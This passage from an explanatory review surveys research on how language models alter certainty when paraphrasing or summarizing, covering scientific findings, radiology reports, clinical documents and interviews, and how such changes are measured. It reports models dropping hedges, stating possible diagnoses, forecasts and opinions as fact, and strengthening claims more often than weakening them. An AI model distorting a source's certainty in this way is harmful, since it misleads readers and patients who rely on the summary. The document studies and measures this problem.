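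In the released version, the model can only withdraw flags that the word lists have raised, so it reduces false alarms but does not help the program catch more bad notes. When Kwon let it add flags too, recall reached 93 percent on the invented phrasings but did not improve on real notes, where all three flags it added were wrong.

Two other figures from the paper, 55 percent and 7 percent, are shares of the notes Kwon had already identified as bad, not of all notes. Of 20 bad notes from conversations full of hearsay, 11 (55 percent) had lost a hedge, attribution, negation or limit on the claim. Of 29 bad notes from business email, 2 (7 percent) had lost one of these, and the other 27 contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. Kwon had labeled 94 usable email notes in all, so those two were about 2 percent of the notes examined. The conversations were written to contain hearsay, so 55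 percent is too high an estimate for ordinary talk.

The gap between the two settings is too large to attribute to chance, but Kwon alone did the labeling, and on a second pass over 40 of the notes gave the same label to only 28. The figures support little beyond the conclusion that lost status is a bigger part of the problem in hearsay than in email.

### Trained certainty scorers

Certainty has degrees, which a program can't measure by checking only whether a hedge is present. It would not detect a change from "probably" to "possibly", for example, because both are hedges. A certainty scorer is a model trained on sentences that people have rated for certainty, and it gives each new sentence a number.

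Belem and colleagues tested two such scorers for scientific findings. Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens published the first in 2021. It labels each of six aspects of a sentence, such as its stated probability and its framing of the finding, as certain, uncertain or not present. Amelie Wuehrl and colleagues trained the second, published in 2024, on overall ratings from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). Wuehrl's team had not released its model, so Belem's team trained a new one on the same data.

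Both scorers output probabilities. Belem's team subtracted the probability of "uncertain" from the probability of "certain" to get a single score. Suppose a scorer gives "Arden may buy Corvo" 10 percent for "certain" and 70 percent for "uncertain", a score of −0.6, and gives "Arden will buy Corvo" 85 percent and 5 percent, a score of 0.8. The change is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4, out of a possible 2.

On the findings that GPT-5.1 and Gemini had edited, the retrained scorer's median change was −1.03 for the weakened versions and only 0.04 for the strengthened ones, so it detected deflation but hardly any inflation. The older scorer had the same fault. In one example, it gave a certainty of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of something, which left almost no room for a stronger version to score higher. The version with "strongly support" got 0.999.

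In a radiology example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", and the retrained scorer registered no change. Missing such a change is a serious fault in a tool for finding claims that have become too strong.

### Checklists

An LLM judge needs no special training, but the person using it has to decide what to ask. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single question of whether a summary is faithful with thirty narrower ones. A language model writes the questions from a description of the task, in five groups of six, and then answers each with a score from 1 to 10. The program averages the scores within each group, and a small neural network trained on English examples uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

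One group is called "Certainty Calibration". Its six questions ask whether the summary:

- presents an uncertain, tentative or conditional claim as definite;
- adds confidence or precision, with words like "proves", that the source does not support;
- reflects likelihoods accurately, keeping "likely", "possible" and "certain" apart;
- omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests";
- attributes claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source;
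- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact.

Another group includes a question about whether something described in the summary as having happened is only planned, proposed or speculative in the source. No other method here tests for this as directly.

An editor can use the answer to one of these questions to decide what kind of error to look for. But the list is biased, because four of the six certainty questions cover only inflation, and only the one about likelihoods would clearly catch a summary that turned "likely" into "possible". The questions about likelihoods and attribution check for something good, while the other four check for faults, so anyone who averages the raw scores has to reverse some of them first.

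With one large model as the judge, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9 percent on summaries in eight languages other than English, and the best competing method reached 72.0 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Both figures are for the overall verdict. Sheth and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the answers to the six certainty questions.

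### Asking a judge to compare two texts

A judge can miss lost hedges if the question it gets is too general. Kwon asked Claude models whether a stored note would mislead a later reader. Of 20 bad notes in a set of 44, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 found 10, while the word lists found 19. The lists had some advantage because Kwon had set one of their thresholds using the same notes. According to their explanations, the judges passed notes because the "core fact" had survived, which is the same mistake that factuality checks make. On the invented phrasings, however, Haiku found 24 of 26 bad notes and the lists found 15.

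Belem and colleagues ask about certainty directly. They write c for the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, and define the certainty difference as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means inflation and a negative δ means deflation. The certainty distortion rate, CD, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of CD↑, the share of pairs with a positive δ, and CD↓, the share with a negative δ.

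Nobody can observe c itself, and asking a model for it did not work. When the team had GPT-5.4 nano score each text separately from 0 to 1, the median difference between originals and edited versions was about zero. They therefore have a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, look at both texts and estimate the difference:

1. The judge sees the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without knowing which is the source.
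2. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each and then says which text presents the main finding more confidently. The options are clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B.
3. It does the same again with the texts in the opposite order, because LLM judges tend to be influenced by position.
4. If both verdicts favor the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.
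5. The result becomes a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

With the swap, the judge's two verdicts conflicted for 7 to 13 percent of paraphrases and 10 to 18 percent of news-style rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. A stronger model, asked to settle the conflicts, called half of them ties and could not resolve another third.

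To validate the judge, the team showed 240 pairs to 129 people. Each person compared 20 pairs, which gave about 11 opinions per pair. People did not agree much with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement score similar to kappa) of about 0.25. The team then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each person's answers and the average of everyone else's. The mean for individuals was 0.34, and the judge scored 0.47. Leaving ties aside, the judge ranked two pairs in the same order as the consensus a little under three quarters of the time, and the average person did so about two thirds of the time. The retrained scorer scored about 0.16 lower than the judge.

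The judge predicts the typical reader's impression better than one randomly chosen reader would. That standard is sensible when readers disagree so much, but it is low, and a single verdict deserves little trust. Some verdicts are hard to defend. For example, a radiology report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

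The judge also reports changes where there may be none. In an earlier test with three possible answers, it recognized 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it labeled only 62 as ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and reported a change in 13, 9 of them toward greater certainty. Some of those 13 changes may be real, since the people who checked such pairs often disagreed about them too. Still, a measured distortion rate of a few percent could come entirely from the judge's errors.

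The validation covers single sentences about science. For longer texts, the judge first has to match claims in the rewrite to claims in the source, and the team has not compared that step with human judgments in the same way. The judge is also asked only about confidence, which is just one part of epistemic status. "Arden has agreed to buy Corvo" and "Arden has bought Corvo" sound equally confident, so a judge could reasonably answer "no clear difference" even though the second sentence presents a planned purchase as completed.

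### A calculation by hand

Here are ten invented claims with their rewrites and the scores a judge might give them in the two orders. The last column shows whether a simple program would flag each pair. The program flags a pair if only one of the texts contains a term from this list: "may", "could", "appear", "possible", "possibly", "probably", "reportedly", "allegedly" and "according to".

| | Source | Rewrite | Two scores | Result | Word list |
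| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Arden may buy Corvo. | Arden will buy Corvo. | 2, 2 | 2 | flag |
| 2 | The drug appears to reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. | 2, 1 | 1 | flag |
| 3 | My sense is that the mayor will resign. | The mayor will resign. | 2, 2 | 2 | no flag |
| 4 | The senator allegedly took bribes. | The senator took bribes. | 2, 2 | 2 | flag |
| 5 | The comet will probably be visible. | The comet will possibly be visible. | −1, −1 | −1 | no flag |
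| 6 | The fire started in the kitchen. | The fire may have started in the kitchen. | −2, −2 | −2 | flag |
| 7 | The museum could reopen this fall. | It is possible that the museum will reopen this fall. | 1, −1 | 0 | no flag |
| 8 | The bridge reportedly needs repairs. | According to reports, the bridge needs repairs. | 0, 0 | 0 | no flag |
| 9 | The swallows appear in April. | The swallows arrive in April. | 0, 0 | 0 | flag |
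| 10 | The firm has 400 employees. | The firm employs 400 people. | 0, 0 | 0 | no flag |

Four results are positive (rows 1 to 4), two are negative (rows 5 and 6) and four are zero:

- CD↑ = 4/10 = 40 percent
- CD↓ = 2/10 = 20 percent
- CD = 6/10 = 60 percent
- ratio of inflation to deflation = 4/2 = 2

Without the order swap, row 7 would have counted as a change, and CD would have been 70 percent. The average result is (2 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2)/10 = 0.4, less than half a step on the judge's scale. Averages hide distortion because increases and decreases cancel out, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

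If the judge's results are right, four of the word list's five flags were correct, a precision of 80 percent. The list caught four of the six real changes, a recall of 67 percent, and its F1 is 0.73. It missed "my sense is", which it does not include, and the change from "probably" to "possibly", because both texts contain a hedge. Its false alarm came from the swallows.

These rates depend on the denominator as much as Kwon's do. Seven of the ten sources contain a hedge or an attribution (rows 1 to 5, 7 and 8), and four of those seven became more certain when rewritten. With the same rewrites and the same judge, a study would report inflation in 57 percent of cases if it included only those seven sources, and in 40 percent if it included all ten.

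## Do paraphrases and summaries keep the source's certainty?

Paraphrases and summaries often change the source's certainty. When Belem and colleagues had five language models paraphrase single scientific findings, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original, depending on the model. Rates in experiments on medical text range from 2 percent to more than 40 percent, partly because researchers count different things.

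### One sentence at a time

The 397 findings came from SPICED, which matches sentences in research papers with news reports and tweets about the same result. The team also took 800 sentences from a Boston hospital's chest X-ray reports. Half of these sentences sounded certain and half uncertain. A model that rewrites one sentence has little room to invent or omit facts, so changes in certainty are easier to isolate.

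Each model paraphrased the scientific findings and the X-ray sentences. It also rewrote the findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray sentences in plain language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the LLM judge from the previous section found any change in certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
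| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Given the judge's own errors, the lowest figure in the table could be mostly noise. The science figures are much too high for that.

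Most of the changes were slight, though. The judge rated the difference as clear in only 4.3 to 15.6 percent of the news-style rewrites. A newspaper editor might accept many of the slight changes, but a clear change in one out of ten would still be a lot for a tool that produces thousands of rewrites.

When the team repeated the analysis with its retrained certainty scorer, the distortion rates fell to between 25 and 36 percent for scientific paraphrases and between 3 and 13 percent for the X-ray sentences. Lower rates were expected because that scorer barely detects increases in certainty. Distortion was still more common in science than in medicine.

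Belem and colleagues suggest that models may slip into familiar wording when paraphrasing general scientific claims because they have seen many of them in training, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs. The instructions probably matter too. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included a rule against copying phrases from the source, which discourages models from reusing "may suggest" even when no substitute is as good. The prompt for X-ray paraphrases had no such rule, and the one for plain language required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

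### Stronger more often than weaker

On the scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened claims 1.5 times as often as it weakened them. The ratio was 1.7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.0 for Qwen3, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, with a ratio of 0.6, while the other four models had ratios between 1.5 and 3.0.

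Some of the examples simply drop a hedge. One source said that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini wrote that it "is" strongest. Other examples change the kind of claim. A paper concluded that 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women with diabetes. Claude's paraphrase said the program "significantly reduced" this fat, which turns an expected benefit into a measured one.

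In the news task, much of the change in certainty came from the verbs. According to one paper, its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, which presents the claim as fact. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", which fits its lower rate of distortion in the table.

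An uncertain sentence has more room to become stronger than weaker, and the reverse is true of a confident one. To test whether this explained the tilt toward stronger claims, the team ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. If room were the only cause, models would strengthen uncertain findings about as often as they weakened confident ones. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings but weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20 percent of the most certain findings, in one case changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

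Compression only partly explains why models' rewrites sound more certain than the source. Shorter rewrites were more likely to add certainty, perhaps because models drop hedges to save words. But several models also strengthened 45 to 55 percent of the findings in news-style rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

The models' opinions don't seem to explain much either. The team asked each model whether it agreed with the scientific claims and found no meaningful correlation between its answers and the changes it made. This is some evidence that the pattern in ChatGPT's headlines about climate change and vaccines doesn't extend to ordinary paraphrasing by newer models.

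### Larger models and repeated rewriting

Most of the five models in the main experiment were small and cheap, so the team tested larger versions on two of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of news-style rewrites, compared with 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 69.5 percent, only slightly less often than Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1 percent, a little more often than GPT-5.4 nano.

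Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 weakened more of the science news findings (31 percent) than it strengthened (15.1 percent). In X-ray paraphrases, however, it strengthened claims far more often than it weakened them.

GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rates on both tasks, at 39.5 percent for news and 11.1 percent for X-rays. It was also the judge, but bias in its own favor probably doesn't explain the result, because the retrained scorer put the GPT models in the same order. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

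A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the main experiment, the models picked among the more likely words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. Greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable word, raised distortion by 9 to 20 percent across the five models, mostly by increasing inflation. Randomness alone therefore doesn't explain the stronger wording, and developers can't remove it by turning the randomness off.

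The team also had each model paraphrase its own output, for five paraphrases in total, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first paraphrase. For X-ray sentences, the share that had been strengthened kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five, and across the models the increase was 13 to 20 percentage points. The share of weakened sentences barely changed.

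In one sentence about an X-ray, the wording changed over repeated rewrites from there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) to they "may be present", and then to they "are present". The medical sources had 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sources. A model therefore has more markers to weaken each time it rewrites a medical text, although Belem and colleagues point out that the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

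### How well do human writers do?

Journalists also make science sound surer than it is, so a fair assessment should compare the models with human writers. SPICED makes this possible because it pairs each finding with a real news sentence about it. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of these human-written sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the five models' news-style rewrites.

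Belem and colleagues do not call this a controlled comparison. The journalists were not given a single sentence and told to rewrite it. They may have read the whole paper, interviewed the researchers or had an editorial reason to change the emphasis. The selection also favors the humans, because the team used only pairs that earlier raters had scored as close matches in content, and nobody screened the models' rewrites that way.

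Another measurement on the same collection gives a much higher figure for people. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people with degrees in the relevant field rate the certainty of 1,600 findings, half from papers and half from news stories or tweets about them. The two ratings differed in 60 percent of the pairs, and the news version was rated more certain in 33 percent of the news pairs.

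The same collection can give both 24 and 60 percent because the methods differ. The raters scored each finding on its own, on a four-point scale, and agreed only moderately, so two equally confident sentences could easily get different scores. Wührl and colleagues had also removed pairs with nearly identical wording, which left fewer pairs likely to show no change. When they merged the four grades into two, 13 percent of the uncertain findings became certain in the report and 15 percent of the certain ones became uncertain. A human rate measured with one method therefore can't serve as the baseline for a model's rate measured with another.

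Research on press releases is older and uses a different standard. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It graded causal claims by strength, ranking "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". It counted dropping "might" as exaggeration, but it also counted turning a correlation into a cause, which is a different mistake.

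Among press releases about correlational studies, 33 percent made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the release exaggerated, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Releases also exaggerated advice to readers in 40 percent of cases, and the relevance of animal research to humans in 36 percent.

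Press releases from leading journals exaggerated less often than the university ones. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found exaggerated causal claims in 21 percent of the journal releases and exaggerated advice in 23 percent. When they combined the two sets, releases with a caveat were no less likely to get news coverage, and the odds that the resulting story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high. This is only a correlation, but it gives press officers little reason to leave caveats out.

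In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that causal overstatement fell from 28 percent of press releases in the first half of 2014 to 13 percent in the same months of 2015, after the first of these studies had attracted wide attention. They acknowledge that the drop may be a coincidence, and say that the 2014 result about advice did not hold up in a later sample, probably because exaggerated advice is hard to define.

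A model that preserves a source's certainty will also repeat any overstatement in that source. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40 percent of the papers with correlational evidence in their sample already made causal claims. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, reviewers of the 50 health studies shared most online judged that 34 percent of the papers and 48 percent of the media articles overstated the evidence for a causal link.

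### Abstracts, articles and transcripts

Because people usually give a language model more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues had the same five models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarize each in one sentence. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots could have written them. The judge ignored claims it could not match between an abstract and its paraphrase or summary.

Certainty changed in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the matched claims, fewer than in the one-sentence tests. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases, a much greater imbalance than in those tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened 21 percent of the claims and weakened fewer than 2 percent. When the models paraphrased 800 full findings sections of X-ray reports or explained them to a patient, certainty changed at a rate of only 2.0 to 5.0 percent. The team regards these results as preliminary because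 the matching step is still unproven.

An earlier study, *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024), tracked uncertainty from articles into their summaries, using GPT-4 for nearly every step. GPT-4 summarized 150 articles from an education website and a self-help blog, then marked the uncertain expressions in the articles and summaries by type. For example, "It may be raining" and "He believes that the Earth is flat" are different types. A program then searched each article for the passage closest to each uncertain sentence in its summary.

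About two thirds of the uncertain expressions in the summaries matched the type in the article (a precision of 0.67). The summaries conveyed about half of the uncertain expressions in the articles' relevant passages (a recall of 0.49). A summary has to leave things out, so the recall figure isn't alarming in itself. The summaries had more uncertain expressions per 100 words than the articles, about 2.7 against 1.5.

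The study's main weakness is its labels. Two linguists found that 58.8 percent of GPT-4's first annotations were correct. After several rounds of correction, 80.4 percent were correct on the two further articles they checked. GPT-4 was both the summarizer and the annotator, so the precision and recall figures mix its mistakes in both roles. The study is one of the first on this question, and its method is more useful than its numbers.

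Summaries of spoken language can lose conversational hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2 7B, to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Hedges such as *kamo* ("might") and *kana* ("I wonder") were much rarer per word in the summaries than in the transcripts. Formal hedges such as *osoraku* ("probably") became more common, but not enough to offset the loss.

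The summaries turned talk into explanatory prose, with fewer hedges but also fewer words that express certainty. The drop in hedges therefore doesn't prove that the summaries made claims sound more certain. Some of the missing hedges, such as *nanka* ("kind of"), are often just filler, and a word count can't show whether any particular claim lost its hedge.

The change in style may still make misleading videos harder to detect. A second model, asked to classify each video as medically sound or misleading, missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos when it had the full transcript and 32 when it had only the summary. Wake and colleagues do not blame lost hedges alone, since the summaries also used less emotional and social language and more institutional and technical terms. All of these changes could make a misleading video look respectable.

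### Possible pneumonia

In a hospital, the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can determine whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark for this from 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program searched them for uncertainty cues and the medical condition that each applied to. It produced 9,184 pairs, such as "cannot be excluded" and "pulmonary embolism", and sorted them into five levels:

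| Level | Typical wording | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain absent | no evidence of, denies | 3,233 |
| Probable present | likely, consistent with | 2,147 |
| Possible present | may be, cannot exclude | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | unclear, equivocal | 467 |
| Not asserted, only under investigation | rule out, evaluate for | 706 |

Three models then summarized each document for the next clinician and rewrote it for the patient. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the condition still appeared in the output. If it did, they recorded whether the model had kept the uncertainty level, removed the cue and stated the condition as definite, made it sound more certain but not definite, or made it sound less certain. The last four columns are percentages of the conditions that still appeared in the output.

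| Model and task | Condition kept | Same level | Stated as definite | Partly more certain | Less certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 47 | 39 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48 | 38 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for clinicians | 55 | 43 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for clinicians | 50 | 46 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
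| gpt-oss-120b, for clinicians | 53 | 44 | 38 | 6 | 2 |

No model kept the source's level of certainty even half the time, and about two in five of the remaining conditions became flat assertions. The rewrites for patients, who are least able to check the evidence, were worse on both counts. BERTScore, an ordinary similarity measure, scored all of these outputs between 82 and 85 percent, so it did not reveal the problem.

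The models may have left out fewer than half of the diagnoses, despite the low figures in the first column. The program looked for the same term, a variant of it or a phrase linked to the same entry in a medical dictionary. It may have counted a condition as missing if a model explained it to a patient in everyday words.

### Why one study finds 2 to 5 percent and another about 40

Both studies used Claude Haiku 4.5 and hospital text from the same family of databases. Belem and colleagues found changed certainty in 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in full X-ray reports, but Du and colleagues found that about 40 percent of conditions had become definite. A hospital that read only one of these papers would misjudge the risk.

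Belem's and Du's rates differ most in what they divide by. Belem's rate covers every sentence the judge could match, and a report needed only one uncertain sentence to get into the sample. Most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear". Du's rate covers only statements that contain one of the cues. Suppose each report has six sentences, about the average in Belem's X-ray data, and only one contains a hedge. A model that removes 40 percent of these hedges would have a rate of 40 percent by Du's method but only about 7 percent by Belem's.

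The choice of texts widens the gap. Du's team prioritized documents that covered many uncertainty levels, and these averaged 572 words, while the X-ray findings averaged about 71. A model has to cut far more to write a short handoff summary of a long hospital stay than to paraphrase six sentences, and the patient version of the X-ray reports followed the order of the original.

Scoring is harder to compare. Under Du's definitions, a reworded hedge does not count as lost if it stays at the same level, so "possible pneumonia" can become "this could be pneumonia" without penalty. But Du and colleagues do not explain how they identified the level in the models' outputs. If they searched for the cues on their list, many good paraphrases would fail. The list contains "may be" and "may represent", for example, but not "may have".

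Plain negations are a bigger puzzle because they make up 35 percent of the pairs, yet "no evidence of pneumonia" expresses hardly any uncertainty. A model that turned it into "pneumonia" would have reversed the finding, which is a much worse error than dropping a hedge. The list of cues contains "no" and "denies" but lacks "not", so a program that relied on it might read "the scan did not show pneumonia" as a definite claim of pneumonia. That would also help explain why the patient versions scored worse, since everyday English uses "not" so often, but this is a guess about the scoring.

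The negations could change the result greatly in either direction. If they make up 35 percent of the conditions that the models kept, as they do of the whole benchmark, an overall rate of 40 percent could mean that anywhere from about 7 to 62 percent of the real hedges disappeared. The low figure assumes that the scoring counted every negation as a flat assertion, and the high figure assumes that the models preserved every negation. Neither extreme is likely, but only separate results for each level could narrow the range, and the paper doesn't give them. The four outcomes also add up to only 84 to 92 percent of the kept conditions in the table's six rows, and the rest are unexplained.

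The benchmark has no level for a condition that is definitely present. If a model changed "the patient has pneumonia" to "the patient may have pneumonia", the scoring would not count the change, because the source contains no cue. This may be one reason Du's team found so little movement away from certainty, only 1 to 2 percent. In Belem's one-sentence medical tests, by comparison, four of the five models weakened between 5 and 10 percent of the sentences, and Llama weakened about 20 percent.

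In the best available comparison, models strengthened 25 to 30 percent of the uncertain X-ray sentences in Belem's one-sentence tests, while 38 to 45 percent became flat assertions in Du's documents. The remaining gap is modest for two studies with different tasks and imperfect measures. A reasonable working estimate is that these models lose the hedge in a hedged medical sentence about a quarter to two fifths of the time. The rate of 2 to 5 percent applies to all sentences in a report, most of which had no hedge to lose.

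### Does it help to ask?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep the source's certainty. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings by adding short instructions, first to preserve the meaning, then not to invent content, and then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion across models fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news-style rewrites.

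The general instructions account for most of this effect, and for at least 17 of the 22 points in the news task. The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors, so that the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. The bias therefore almost vanishes when averaged over thousands of rewrites, but a single rewrite still has about a 40 percent chance of conveying the wrong degree of certainty.

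Du and colleagues used a longer "guarded" prompt, which told the models to add nothing to the source and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". In clinician summaries, the share of conditions that kept their original level of certainty rose from 43–46 percent to 56–63 percent, and flat assertions fell to 24–29 percent. In patient versions, the share that kept their level of certainty rose less, to 43–48 percent. The prompt also asked for the original level of detail, and the models kept more conditions with it, so the warning about hedges may not explain all of the improvement.

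To test whether the models understood the hedges, the team showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short snippets, explained the five levels of certainty, and asked it to quote the cue for a given condition and name its level. It was right 78.4 percent of the time. It did best on plain negations and worst on "possible", which it had trouble telling apart from neighboring levels. When it ranked snippets by certainty, it got the whole order right for 86 percent of pairs but only 48 percent of sets of five.

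Some of those errors may come from the benchmark, since even a perfect reader would have disagreed with some of its answers. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged that the program had extracted the condition and its cue correctly in 82 percent of the cases they checked, and the published list puts "possible" and "could be" at different levels.

The models' most common error was to omit the hedge. Confusing "possible" with "probable" would not explain this, because it would lead to the wrong hedge instead. Du and colleagues conclude that the models can mostly recognize uncertainty when asked about it, but give it too little priority when they also have to write something short and fluent.

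## Do models keep planned, predicted and past events apart?

A rewrite can get the timing of an event wrong even if it sounds no surer than its source, as when a planned purchase becomes a completed one. Language models make three errors of this kind. They present plans and forecasts as settled, treat one study's findings as always true, and deny events that happened after their training data ended.

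### Plans and predictions told as fact

In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had five language models summarize 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, with three topics for each conversation. Linguists checked the nearly 4,000 sentences in these summaries and sorted the errors into seven types, two of which concern epistemic status.

In a tense or modality error, the summary changes the time of an event or replaces a word like "might" with one like "must". For example, one source said a judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate without passing, but the summary said the judge "has allowed" them to "potentially graduate", which moved the uncertainty from the permission to the graduation. In another type of error, the summary leaves out who held an opinion and states it as fact. A travel expert told CNN he thought the airlines had forfeited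 their right to operate without government intervention, and a summary stated this as fact.

The best of the five models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got 8.8 percent of sentences wrong when it summarized the main topics of the interviews, and 4.4 percent for the council meetings. The five models averaged 17.5 and 14.4 percent. These rates cover all seven types of error, so they are upper limits for errors of tense and modality. The models are also long out of date.

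Even a separate rate for tense errors would not measure how often summaries misreport forecasts. In the same CNN interview, a government report on airline service was due within hours, and the expert said what he thought it would contain. A summary stated that the report "will show" that airlines had not fully kept their promises, without attributing the forecast to him. The linguists correctly classed this as an opinion stated as fact, so misreported forecasts fall under at least two error types. The expert also called government intervention inevitable, but another summary said only that it "may be needed". The linguists didn't mark that change, although it weakens his prediction a good deal.

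Newer work has not filled the gap. *InFi-Check* (2026) lists "Modifying Predictions" among its ways of creating false statements, with an example about whether US box-office takings should still reach $9 billion. But it creates these errors on purpose, so it can't show how often models make them unprompted. Counting such errors automatically is also difficult. GPT-4 missed 69 percent of the wrong sentences in Tang's main-topic interview summaries. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still detected unsupported sentences poorly when given Tang's error types, but did much better with a more detailed scheme.

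No study seems to have examined forecasts separately, so it is unknown how often current models report them as facts. But it does happen. For example, a phone alert named the winner of a darts final before the match took place, as the next section discusses.

### One forecast, cut four times

Suppose a news story contains the sentence "The bank forecasts 2.1% growth in 2027, with a range of 1.2 to 3.0". A model can reach "Growth will be 2.1%" through a series of small cuts:

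| Version | What this cut removed |
| --- | --- |
| The bank forecasts 2.1% growth in 2027, with a range of 1.2 to 3.0. | nothing yet |
| The bank forecasts 2.1% growth in 2027. | the range |
| The forecast for growth in 2027 is 2.1%. | the forecaster |
| Growth will be 2.1% in 2027. | the word "forecast" |
| Growth will be 2.1%. | the date |

An editor in a hurry might accept any one of these cuts, but together they leave the reader not knowing who made the prediction, which year it covers or how far off it could be. Even the original lacks the date the bank made the forecast, which matters because banks revise forecasts several times a year.

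The loss of the range is easy to underestimate. Suppose the bank means that growth has a 70 percent chance of falling within it, and that the uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on 2.1. The range extends 0.9 points to each side. On a normal curve, the middle 70 percent lies within about 1.04 standard deviations of the center, so one standard deviation is

0.9 / 1.04 ≈ 0.87 points

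The curve's height at its center is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation. The chance that growth comes out between 2.05 and 2.15, and so rounds to 2.1, is roughly that height times the width of the interval:

0.1 × 0.399 / 0.87 ≈ 0.046

The bank would expect "Growth will be 2.1%", taken literally, to be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Few readers take economic forecasts that literally, but even a reader who allows for some error can't tell from this wording that the bank considered 1.2% quite possible. The short sentence "The bank forecasts growth of about 2% in 2027" would have avoided most of the misunderstanding.

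The fourth version sounds natural because English uses "will" for schedules, promises and predictions alike. Suppose Arden is due to complete the purchase on Friday and has promised to keep Corvo's staff, and analysts expect it to raise Corvo's prices. A summary could read "Arden will complete the purchase on Friday, keep Corvo's staff and raise its prices". It doesn't show which claim is a schedule, which is a promise and which is a prediction, so a reader wouldn't know to check whether the date has moved, whether Arden keeps its word, or how accurate the analysts have been.

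### When "did" becomes "does"

Changing a finding from the past tense to the present makes a result about a study's participants appear to apply to people in general. One medical abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. In its summary, ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

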